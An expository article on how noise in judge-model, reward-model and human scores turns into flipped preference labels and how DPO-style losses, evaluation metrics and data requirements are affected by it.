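# How measurement noise affects language models trained on preferences and rankings

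## How scores become preference labels and a training loss

Preference training is a common stage in training language models. Developers first train a model to continue text, then to follow instructions from worked examples. They then adjust it using comparisons, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one as better. Sometimes a person reads both responses and picks the better one. Often, though, the label comes from two separate scores, one for each response. These scores may come from a person's ratings, a reward model (a model trained to predict a score), a judge model (a language model prompted to grade responses) or an automatic test.

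A judge model that gives a response 8.1 on one run may give it 7.8 on the next. When two responses are close in quality, a label computed from their scores can be effectively random, yet the usual training losses weight it like any other label. What happens in training to pairs whose scores differ by less than the measurement error? Does the model learn the noise in their labels, or does the noise average out over many pairs? How much does the noise reduce performance?

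### From two scores to one label

Suppose a developer samples two responses, A and B, to a prompt asking why bread rises, and a judge model scores them from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.1. A gets 8.1 and B gets 8.0. The developer's script marks A as chosen and B as rejected, saves the prompt with the two texts in that order, and discards the scores. If B had been muddled and scored 3.1, the script would have saved a record of the same form with the same label, so nobody who opens the dataset later can tell whether the gap was 0.1 or 5.

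*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected about 64,000 prompts with four responses each and had GPT-4 rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used these data to train a chat model of the same name. It averaged each response's four ratings, labelled the response with the highest mean as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, and kept only the prompt and the two texts. It drew the rejected response at random, instead of always using the lowest scorer, to add variety and make the training task harder. Random draws also produce some pairs with nearly equal scores. If the four means are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2, the 4.5 response has a one-in-three chance of being paired with the 4.25 response, and that gap is equivalent to one point on one of the four aspects.

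*Tulu 3* (2024) describes nearly the same recipe with GPT-4o as the judge. The pipeline in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) is more selective. A judge model scores responses in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the developers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, breaking ties randomly with a fixed seed. They select pairs with large score differences, which leaves fewer pairs with small gaps, but the selected pairs count equally whether their scores differ by 3 or 9.

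There is some direct evidence that the discarded score gap matters, though it comes from image generators. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) used a reward model to score several images per prompt, then compared training on all the pairs, the pairs with the largest gaps, and pairs with small gaps. Training on large-gap pairs improved the model faster and gave the best final result, while training on small-gap pairs improved it slowly. The comparison does not show whether small-gap pairs did badly because many of their labels were wrong or because the model can learn little from two nearly equal images, even with a correct label.

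### Noise, the noise floor and near-ties

Measurement noise is the part of a score that would change if the judge scored the same response again. Suppose repeated scores of A and of B each have a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so two equally good responses will commonly score about 0.4 points apart. The size of difference that noise alone commonly produces is called the noise floor. The observed gap of 0.1 between A and B is well below this floor, and a gap of 5 is far above it.

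The true gap is the actual difference in quality, which no one observes. If B is actually a slightly better explanation, the label favouring A is a flipped label. If the true gap is small compared with the noise floor, the pair is a near-tie, whatever the scores were. With the numbers above and normally distributed noise, two equally good responses have an observed gap of 0.8 or more about 6% of the time, so a developer cannot identify near-ties from the scores alone.

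In one simulation in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a trusted reward model's scores as the truth, added Gaussian noise to each response's score, and counted a label as noisy when it disagreed with the original scores. A label is more likely to flip when the true gap between the two responses' scores is small relative to the noise.

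Dataset builders know that scores vary between runs. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses to a prompt in a single query so that it would apply one standard to them. That helps with comparisons within a prompt, but a second query could still return different scores. Rescoring also doesn't reveal consistent bias. A judge model that favours long answers will do so every time, which flips labels without making scores vary between runs. To guard against this, the LLM-jp-4 developers excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

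### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to a training loss one needs a model of how quality produces preferences. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y) for its quality, and sets

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive differences. If one point from the judge equaled one unit of r, which is not guaranteed, the better response would win 52.5% of comparisons at a true gap of 0.1 and 99.3% at a true gap of 5.

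The model therefore predicts that labels on near-ties will split almost evenly. But a split is visible only when several people or several runs label the same pair, and the usual dataset has one label per pair.

### The DPO loss and its margin

The older way to use such labels has two steps. Developers fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins from the same goal: make the expected reward high, minus β times the divergence from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model before preference training. That goal has a known best solution,

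π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole response y, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for it, β is a positive constant that sets how costly it is to move away from the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

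Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. It cancels. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, what remains is

z = β { log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] }

DPO loss = −log σ(z), averaged over all pairs.

The quantity z is the DPO margin. Suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −120 and B a log-probability of −110, and some training changes these to −115 and −111. A has gone up by 5 and B has gone down by 1. With β = 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, z is 0.1 × (5 + 1) = 0.6, so σ(z) is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so z is 0 for every pair and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

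Rafailov and colleagues describe β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as an implicit reward because it takes the place of a reward model's score. The margin is the difference between two implicit rewards, and σ(z) is the trained model's probability that the chosen response is better. Training builds new scores from log-probabilities, using only the direction of each original comparison and not the judge's scores of 8.1 and 8.0. A flipped label swaps y_w and y_l, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes explicit that this reverses the sign of the margin.

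A formula in Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, helps show what the loss does with a single label. Let α be the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If DPO reached its optimum on perfect data, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's would equal the reference model's ratio multiplied by (α / (1 − α)) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the ratio should rise by a factor of about 2.7 for a pair that splits raters 52.5 to 47.5, and by roughly e⁵⁰ for a pair that splits them 99.3 to 0.7. Taking one label at face value means setting α = 1, which makes the optimal ratio infinite for both pairs. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single vote with unanimity in this way. Real training stops long before the ratio becomes infinite, but it pushes the ratio in the same direction for the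 near-tie as for the clear win.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) makes a similar point using a likelihood ratio. Log 2 minus a pair's loss equals the log of the label's probability under the trained model divided by its probability if the two responses were equally good. For A and B above, the ratio is 0.65 to 0.5, or 1.3. Minimising the loss means raising this ratio on every pair, including pairs whose responses are almost equally good. The paper also derives β as a fraction whose denominator includes the spread of annotators' biases, so noisier annotators imply a smaller β. Using a single β for a whole dataset therefore assumes the same level of noise throughout, which seems unlikely for any real collection of prompts.

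### IPO and the hinge loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that several methods share DPO's construction and differ only in the function they apply to the margin. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write the three best-known of these methods as follows.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Margin at which the loss is smallest |
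|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic loss) | log(1 + e^(−z)), the same as −log σ(z) | none: it keeps falling as z grows |
| IPO (squared loss) | (z − ½)² | z = ½ |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | max(0, 1 − z) | any z of 1 or more |

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) was a response to DPO's loss having no minimum. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the argument that a separately learned reward function had been limiting how far the model drifted, and that without one DPO can drift towards a model that always gives the same response. IPO's squared loss restores a limit by penalising margins that are too large as well as too small. But *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that the target is ½ for every pair, whatever the true gap, so the 0.1-point pair and the 5-point pair get the same target.

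Notation differs between papers. Tang and colleagues write IPO with a target of 1 instead of ½, which is the same loss with β doubled, up to a constant factor. The hinge loss in the table also differs from the original. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied the hinge to the plain log-probabilities of the two responses, with no reference model in that term. They added a second term that rewards the model for assigning probability to a known good response, which keeps it near its starting point.

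None of the three functions takes the score gap as an input, so nothing in their inputs shows that a pair was nearly tied.

### Preference accuracy and win rate

Researchers judge the trained model in two ways. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model orders correctly by its DPO margin (z above zero). Win rate is how often a scorer prefers the model's outputs to those of a named comparison model or text, so it depends on the comparison chosen. Gao and colleagues measured wins against the model as it was before preference training, whereas Zhao and colleagues also measured them against human-written summaries.

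Noise affects both held-out accuracy and win rate. If the held-out labels come from the same judge as the training labels and 20% of them are flipped, a model that orders every pair correctly will score 80%. A noisy scorer pulls the win rate towards 50%.

Even with perfect labels, higher preference accuracy does not guarantee a higher win rate, because preference accuracy is measured on fixed texts in a dataset and win rate on what the model writes. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), a change to the model lowers the DPO loss by improving how the model orders two responses in the dataset. The same change lowers the win rate because it also shifts probability towards poor responses that the dataset never covered.

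Chen and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia 2.8B, a small model even for 2024. They tracked its ranking accuracy and its win rate on 500 prompts, as judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in DPO training. As the model's weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

Ranking accuracy is a stricter test than preference accuracy because it requires the chosen response to have the higher probability outright. The margin of 0.6 between A and B counts as correct for preference accuracy, but A, with a log-probability of −115, is still less probable than B, at −111. By Chen and colleagues' theorem, the loss on that pair would have to fall from 0.44 to 0.31 before the order reversed. Such reversals were rare in their Pythia run. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10%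 of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Their experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about preference accuracy as defined here, but newer work still finds a gap between held-out measures and win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that validation loss was a poor guide to win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of chat prompts with a judge model, and is therefore unreliable for deciding when to stop training.

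## How noise in scores turns into wrong labels

If the noise in the scores is Gaussian, short formulas give the chance of a flipped label on a single pair and the flip rate of a whole dataset.

### The chance of a flip on one pair

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The observed gap is then the true gap plus noise with standard deviation √2·s, and the label flips when that noise favours the worse response by more than the true gap:

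P(flip) = Φ(−true gap / (√2·s)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With s = 1, the chance is 50% at a true gap of 0, 36% at 0.5, 24% at 1, 8% at 2 and 2% at 3. Only the ratio of gap to noise counts. For the judge in the bread example, with s = 0.3, a true gap of 0.1 gives a 41% chance of a flip and a true gap of 1 gives about 1%.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this formula to work backwards from people's judgments and place handwriting samples and children's drawings on a scale of excellence. If 76% of judgments favour one sample over another, the gap between them is s. Thurstone had no proof that the fluctuations in people's judgments were normal, but he kept the assumption because the resulting scales agreed closely with experiments. The assumption can only be approximate for a judge model that gives whole-number scores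 from 1 to 10, and the approximation is probably poor near the top of the scale.

Thurstone's general law also covers noise that two responses share. A reader in a generous mood may overrate both responses, and the shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two noise terms have correlation r, the noise in the gap has standard deviation s·√(2(1 − r)). With s = 1 and a true gap of 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a flip from 24% to 16%. This is the statistical reason to score all the responses to a prompt in one query, as Cui and colleagues did. But if an excellent response makes its neighbour look worse than usual, r is negative and flips become more common. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be slight for things as complex as handwriting.

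### The flip rate of a whole dataset

A dataset mixes pairs with many different true gaps, so its flip rate ε is an average over gaps that no one observes. The average has a simple form if true quality is also Gaussian. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality among responses to the same prompt. The reliability of the scores is

R = τ² / (τ² + s²),

the share of their variance that comes from true quality. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define reliability in the same way for numbers computed from trained models, such as how hard a training example is. If the two responses in each pair are a random draw, then

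ε = arccos(√R) / π.

The true gap has variance 2τ² and the observed gap has variance 2τ² + 2s², so their correlation is √R. After we rescale both gaps to have variance 1, the observed gap is √R times the true gap plus √(1 − R) times an independent noise term. If we plot the true gap and the noise term as the two coordinates of a point, the points scatter around the origin equally in all directions. The sign of the true gap depends on which side of one line through the origin the point falls, and the sign of the observed gap depends on a second line through the origin, at an angle of arccos(√R) to the first. The signs disagree when the point lands in one of the two wedges between the lines, which happens with probability arccos(√R)/π. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives this argument as a proof of Sheppard's formula.

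At R = 0.5, where true quality and noise contribute equally to the variance, noise flips 25% of labels. The rate is 35% at R = 0.2, 15% at R = 0.8, and still 10% at R = 0.9.

The R in this formula should be calculated among responses to the same prompt. R is higher when calculated over the whole dataset, because some prompts get better answers than others, and those differences add to the variance of the scores but cancel within a pair. Suppose the noise has variance 1, true quality varies with variance 1 among responses to the same prompt, and average quality varies with variance 4 from prompt to prompt. R is then 5/6 over the whole dataset, which would suggest a flip rate of 13%, but only 0.5 within a prompt, so the actual rate is 25%.

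### A check against simulated noise

Gao and colleagues ran their simulations at fixed flip rates, so they had to find the noise level that produced each rate. They took 1,000 examples from each training set and raised the noise in steps of 0.01 until the target share of labels had flipped. The noise levels they list can be used to test the formula, because the underlying quality scores were not designed to be Gaussian.

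Since arccos(√R) equals arctan(s/τ), the formula predicts that a flip rate of ε needs noise of τ·tan(πε). The value of τ is unknown, but one setting is enough to determine it. The table shows predictions for the other settings using τ fitted at the 20% setting, for Reddit TL;DR (summaries of forum posts) and Anthropic-Helpful (conversations with an assistant).

| Target flip rate | TL;DR: predicted noise | TL;DR: noise used | Anthropic: predicted noise | Anthropic: noise used |
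|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | (fitted) | 1.55 | (fitted) | 0.89 |
| 30% | 2.94 | 2.90 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 6.57 | 6.50 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 45% | 13.5 | 13.0 | 7.73 | 8.75 |

The TL;DR predictions are within 4% throughout. On the Anthropic data, the formula increasingly underestimates the noise at flip rates above 30%, by 12% at the last setting. This error matters little because the flip rate hardly responds to extra noise once it nears 50%. At a noise of 8.75, the formula gives a flip rate of 45.6% instead of 45%, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 examples.

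The check supports only one of the two assumptions, that differences in quality, as measured by Gao and colleagues' reward model, are close enough to Gaussian for the formula to work. The researchers added the Gaussian noise themselves, so the check doesn't test whether a real judge's noise is Gaussian.

### Observed gaps overstate true gaps

The formula for a single pair needs the true gap, and a developer has only the observed gap, g. Using g in its place makes labels look safer than they are. A large observed gap tends to be partly luck, since noise that widens a gap is more likely to produce one than noise that narrows it. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the true gap behind an observed gap g is R·g on average, with a standard deviation of √(2R)·s. The label is wrong if the true gap has the opposite sign to g, so

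P(wrong label, given g) = Φ(−√R·g / (√2·s)).

The table gives the chance of a wrong label at s = 1.

| Size of gap | If it is the true gap | If it is the observed gap, R = 0.5 | If it is the observed gap, R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 40% | 44% |
| 1 | 24% | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 17% |

At R = 0.2, when the observed gap between two scores is three times the noise in a single score, the label is still wrong about one time in six. A fixed threshold such as "keep pairs that differ by at least 2 points" gives very different error rates depending on how much the responses to each prompt really vary.

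The correction depends on an estimate of R, which can be poor. Li and Ni estimated reliabilities for two measures of how hard an image is to classify, and some estimates were negative, so √R did not exist. They used a textbook correction that divides by the square roots of the reliabilities, and it gave impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, in 70 of 100 image classes. The correction here multiplies by √R, so a small estimate can't inflate the result in this way. But when the estimate of R is close to zero, the scores are weak evidence about which response in any pair is better.

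### Best-versus-worst pairs

So far the pairs have been drawn at random. But Zephyr paired the top-scoring response with a random one from the same batch, and LLM-jp-4 pairs it with the worst. Both are versions of a construction that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, 2026) describes as widely used.

Suppose a judge scores eight equally good responses, so the scores differ only through noise. The highest score will exceed the lowest by about 2.85·s on average, compared with a gap of 1.13·s for a random pair. With s = 0.3, the average gap between highest and lowest is 0.85 points. Anyone who mistook 2.85·s for a true difference in quality would calculate a 2% chance of a wrong label, even though neither response is better and there is no right label. Choosing a random partner for the top scorer reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With four equally good responses,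 the top score exceeds a random one of the other three by about 1.37·s on average.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines it, for experiments that compare several treatments, as the amount by which the selected treatment's estimate exceeds its true mean. In a best-versus-worst pair, it affects both scores. With eight equally good responses, the top score is on average about 1.42·s too high and the bottom score about 1.42·s too low.

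The observed-gap formula already allows for this if R is right for the prompt, because the scores are the only evidence about quality and picking the highest and lowest adds no further evidence. For the eight equal responses, τ is 0, so R is 0 and the formula gives 50% whatever the gap. But some prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, get eight responses of nearly the same quality. Using one average R for the whole dataset makes a gap produced by noise on those prompts look like a real difference.

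Best-versus-worst selection is still useful when responses really differ, because it picks out the pairs that are easiest to order. At R = 0.5, the flip rate is 25% for random pairs and about 4% for best-versus-worst pairs from eight responses. However, the selected pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model less well. Pukdee shows that when both responses come from the same batch, generally no set of quality numbers reproduces the resulting preferences exactly, although the fitted rewards approach well-behaved targets as the batches get larger.

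### Random, gap-dependent and systematic noise

Scoring noise is only one source of wrong labels. The chance that a label is flipped depends on different things in each of the three kinds of label noise. We write d for the size of the true gap.

| Kind of noise | Chance of a flip on one pair |
|---|---|
| Random | ε, the same for every pair |
| Gap-dependent | Φ(−d / (√2·s)), or the logistic version, 1 − σ(d / ω) |
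| Systematic | Φ(−(d + b) / (√2·s)), where b is the judge's bias towards the better response, negative if it favours the worse one |

Random noise arises from slips unrelated to the responses, such as a mistaken click or a script that swaps two columns. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) writes it as a channel between the preference and the record. If an unspoiled label would favour the first response with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability

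(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p.

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.74. According to the paper, ε is identifiable from the labels only if it is below ½, because a flip rate of 90% produces the same records as a flip rate of 10% with every preference reversed.

Independent errors in the scores produce gap-dependent noise. The Gaussian version is also used outside preference training. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) studies it as probit noise, with an example's distance from a classifier's boundary in place of the true gap, and *DrEM* (2026) uses it in video recommendation to estimate how likely noisy predictions are to put two items in the wrong order. In the logistic version, which Im and Li use, ω sets how uncertain the labels are, and at ω = 1 the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

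Choosing Gaussian or logistic noise makes little difference. Gao and colleagues tuned both to the same flip rates, and at every rate below 50% the Gaussian setting was 1.6 to 1.8 times the logistic one, close to the usual factor of 1.7 for matching a normal curve to a logistic one. This also suggests that their listed noise applies to the gap between scores, although their definition applies it to each score. The check above used only ratios, so it holds either way.

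Papers differ on whether a gap-dependent flip is an error. If 45% of careful readers prefer the slightly worse response, their votes are flipped labels relative to the true gap, but the Bradley–Terry model also predicts such votes when the gap is small. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) treats a judge model's reversal of its own verdict on a close pair as expected noise, which averages out over many comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) is more cautious about such verdicts, having found that two judge models often changed their pick between runs when they had scored the two responses almost equally. Gap-dependent flips can affect many labels. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless version.

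The same pattern should appear wherever people compare nearly equal things. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments of which of two pairs shows the stronger preference, and simulates annotators whose answers flip most often when the two preferences are similar in strength.

Systematic noise depends on a feature that should not affect the score. Suppose s = 1, the true gap is 1, and the judge adds 1.5 points to whichever response is longer. If the better response is longer, the chance of a flip falls from 24% to 4%. If the worse response is longer, it rises to 64%, whereas random or gap-dependent noise cannot raise it above 50%. Reducing s makes a flip even more likely when the worse response is longer, and a perfectly consistent judge with this bias would get every such pair wrong.

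Experimenters can create systematic noise deliberately. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips labels according to response length, so that the data favour shorter answers, and compares the results with those of random flips. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes noise more generally, using one flip rate for when the first response is better and another for when the second is, and lets both depend on the features of the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models human annotation as a true preference followed by a possible reversal, and trains a classifier to predict the reversals from features of the pair. Both models can represent all three kinds of noise, but researchers have to estimate the flip rates, usually without any true labels.

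### How many more pairs noise requires

Random flips weaken the signal in preference labels. If a label counts as +1 when it favours the better response and −1 when it favours the worse one, correct labels average 1. With a flip rate of ε, the average falls to (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. A dataset with 20% of its labels flipped therefore keeps 60% of its signal rather than 80%, because each flipped label also cancels a correct one.

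Flipped labels increase the number of pairs needed faster than they weaken the signal. Suppose a model has to learn whether worked examples improve an explanation, from pairs that also differ in tone, accuracy and much else. Each pair alone provides little evidence, and the variation between pairs is about the same at any flip rate ε. Averaging over n pairs shrinks that variation in proportion to 1/√n, while the flips shrink the signal to 1 − 2ε of its clean size. To restore the original ratio of signal to variation, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That means 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

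A theorem by Im and Li has nearly the same form. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts cluster around two directions, one for each preferred answer, and they consider only the early part of training. When the model is trained on N pairs with randomly flipped labels, its error on new pairs stays close to zero as long as ε is below ½ by at least a constant times √(log N / N). The number of pairs needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from a logarithmic factor. The constant is larger when the clusters are more diffuse, so the theorem allows less noise when the data are harder to separate.

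The rule is probably too pessimistic for gap-dependent noise, because the flips fall mostly on pairs where the two responses hardly differ. Consider a simple learner that estimates how much each feature contributes to quality by averaging the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. If quality is a weighted sum of Gaussian features, scoring noise reduces the signal in that average to a fraction √R of its original size, while random flips reduce it to 1 − 2ε. At R = 0.5, scoring noise flips 25% of labels, and the learner needs twice as many pairs as it would with clean labels. It would need four times as many if the same share of labels were flipped at random. But language models are more complex learners, and in Gao and colleagues' training runs the different kinds of noise did similar harm at equal flip rates.

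*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers a little evidence that gap-dependent noise averages out. When noise changed a third of the labels, the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper hypothesizes that the fit was looser because more samples are needed before the noise averages out.

More data does not help with systematic noise. In the length example, the pairs whose worse response is longer have a flip rate of 64%, so their labels average −0.28, and collecting more of these pairs strengthens the evidence for the wrong response.

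## How noisy the scores are in practice, and what repeated scoring buys

The formulas so far take the noise s as given. Measuring it requires scoring the same response more than once, which few studies do. Most compare two sources of labels, such as a reward model and a person, and count how often they disagree. That count includes disagreements caused by bias and by real differences in what people want, as well as by noise, so it is not a flip rate.

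### People

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of the pairs. The figure was 74% where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, that difference could be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if judgments are noisier when the gap between responses is smaller.

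If all pairs were equally hard, a 68% match would imply a flip rate of about 20%, not 32%, meaning that about 20% of verdicts depart from the person's own usual preference. Two verdicts that each have a 20% chance of departing from it match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 0.68. The flip rate may be lower, because a change to "about the same" counted as a mismatch even though it didn't reverse the preference.

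The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between people. In 2024, Gao and colleagues listed a noise rate of 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* lists human agreement on MT-Bench as 81% and cites the same original study, so the 19% appears to be how often two people disagree, rather than how often one person differs from a known answer. If mistakes caused all of that disagreement, each person would be wrong about 11% of the time.

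But some of the disagreement comes from taste, or from reading the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human preferences.) Each annotator could give identical answers on a retest and still disagree with the others. When annotators disagree about two responses for this reason, there is no single true gap between the responses, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the group's average preference.

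Retests reveal people who have no settled preference and answer because the task requires it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any annotators leaves fewer votes, so some close majorities would have changed anyway. But the researchers also found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, and extra votes from the same people would not average that out.

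A dataset builder can roughly separate mistakes from taste by asking some annotators the same question twice. If people match their own earlier answers much more often than they match each other, most of their disagreement comes from stable differences between them.

### Judge models

The most detailed repeated-trial data come from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which collected over 10,000 judgments from two small OpenAI models used as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two responses 50 times and also scored each response separately 50 times, from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons differed from its majority verdict on the same question. If a developer runs 100 comparisons once each, about 14 will differ from the verdict that 50 runs would give. Taking the majority of 11 runs for each comparison lowers this to about 5. These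 figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may itself be wrong.

Instability varied widely between questions. On the median question, only 4–6% of comparisons went against the majority, but on 28% of questions, more than 20% did. Majority voting therefore helps less than it would if every question had the average rate of 13.6%. In that case, a majority vote of three would leave about 5 wrong outcomes in 100, and a majority vote of 11 would leave fewer than 1. In the study, three votes left about 10, because the remaining errors were concentrated on close questions. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 votes each to reach 90% reliability.

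The study reports a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, measured across questions rather than across answers to one question. Differences between questions therefore count as signal, even though they cancel when two answers to the same question are compared.

We can roughly estimate R within a question from other figures in the study. Repeated scores of one response had a standard deviation of about 0.60. The average scores of the two responses to a question differed by only 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini was. If true gaps are Gaussian and both judges are equally noisy, R is about 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.21 for GPT-4.1-mini, and labels computed from single scores would flip about 42% and 35% of the time. The Gaussian assumption is doubtful because the scores averaged above 9 on a scale that stops at 10. The study also deliberately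 used pairs of similarly good responses, so an ordinary dataset should have a higher R.

Direct comparison was much more repeatable. Asked to choose between two responses in one prompt, the same judges went against their usual verdict 14% of the time, compared with 35% or more. Repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, since a judge can prefer the wrong response every time. Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's sampling) to zero lowered the 14% rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but when two responses are nearly tied, the judge may just be repeating an arbitrary choice. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. The two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

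Newer judges have similar problems. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the two responses in each LLMBar pair, which are designed to mislead judges. The swap changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12–15% of those from the much stronger MiniMax M2 series.

### Reward models

A trained reward model gives the same text essentially the same score every time, so estimating s by rescoring would give a value near zero. The scores can still be wrong, and retraining the model would change them.

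*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures this second kind of variation. It trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs, all starting from the small model Gemma-2B-IT, and calculated the variance of their ten scores for each response. To save computation, the models shared a frozen base and differed only in the final layer that outputs the score, so fully retrained models would probably vary more. But the variance of individual scores can overstate how often labels would change, because one model can score every response to a prompt two points higher than another does and still produce identical labels. The variance of the gap between two responses' scores is therefore a better measure of how often retraining would flip a label.

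Comparisons with existing labels are more common. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored the pairs in five open DPO datasets with a reward model built on Llama 3. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 data, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed with the labels more often on the fifth, a dataset of code, perhaps because errors in code are easier to spot. A second reward model gave broadly similar results.

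If the dataset and the reward model make independent and equally common errors, 75% agreement could mean that each is wrong about 15% of the time. But errors that both make, such as preferring the longer response, don't appear as disagreements, so the true flip rate could be higher. Some of the 25% disagreement may also come from errors that only the reward model makes. On the pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* where users strongly preferred one response, off-the-shelf reward models predicted the choice only 59% of the time, and a prompted judge model 60%. Both chose the personalised response much more often than users did, a preference that repeated scoring would not remove.

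### Benchmarks, training runs and run times

Some preference labels come from tests instead of opinions. A developer may label the faster of two programs, or the training script that reaches the lower loss, as chosen. Developers also use test scores to decide which preference-training method works better.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The largest were on AIME'24, a mathematics test of 30 questions, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The top of that range looks too high, because the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points if the answers to 30 questions vary independently. The largest values may be ranges across runs rather than standard deviations. Even a standard deviation of 5 points would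 hide most of the improvements developers hope to detect.

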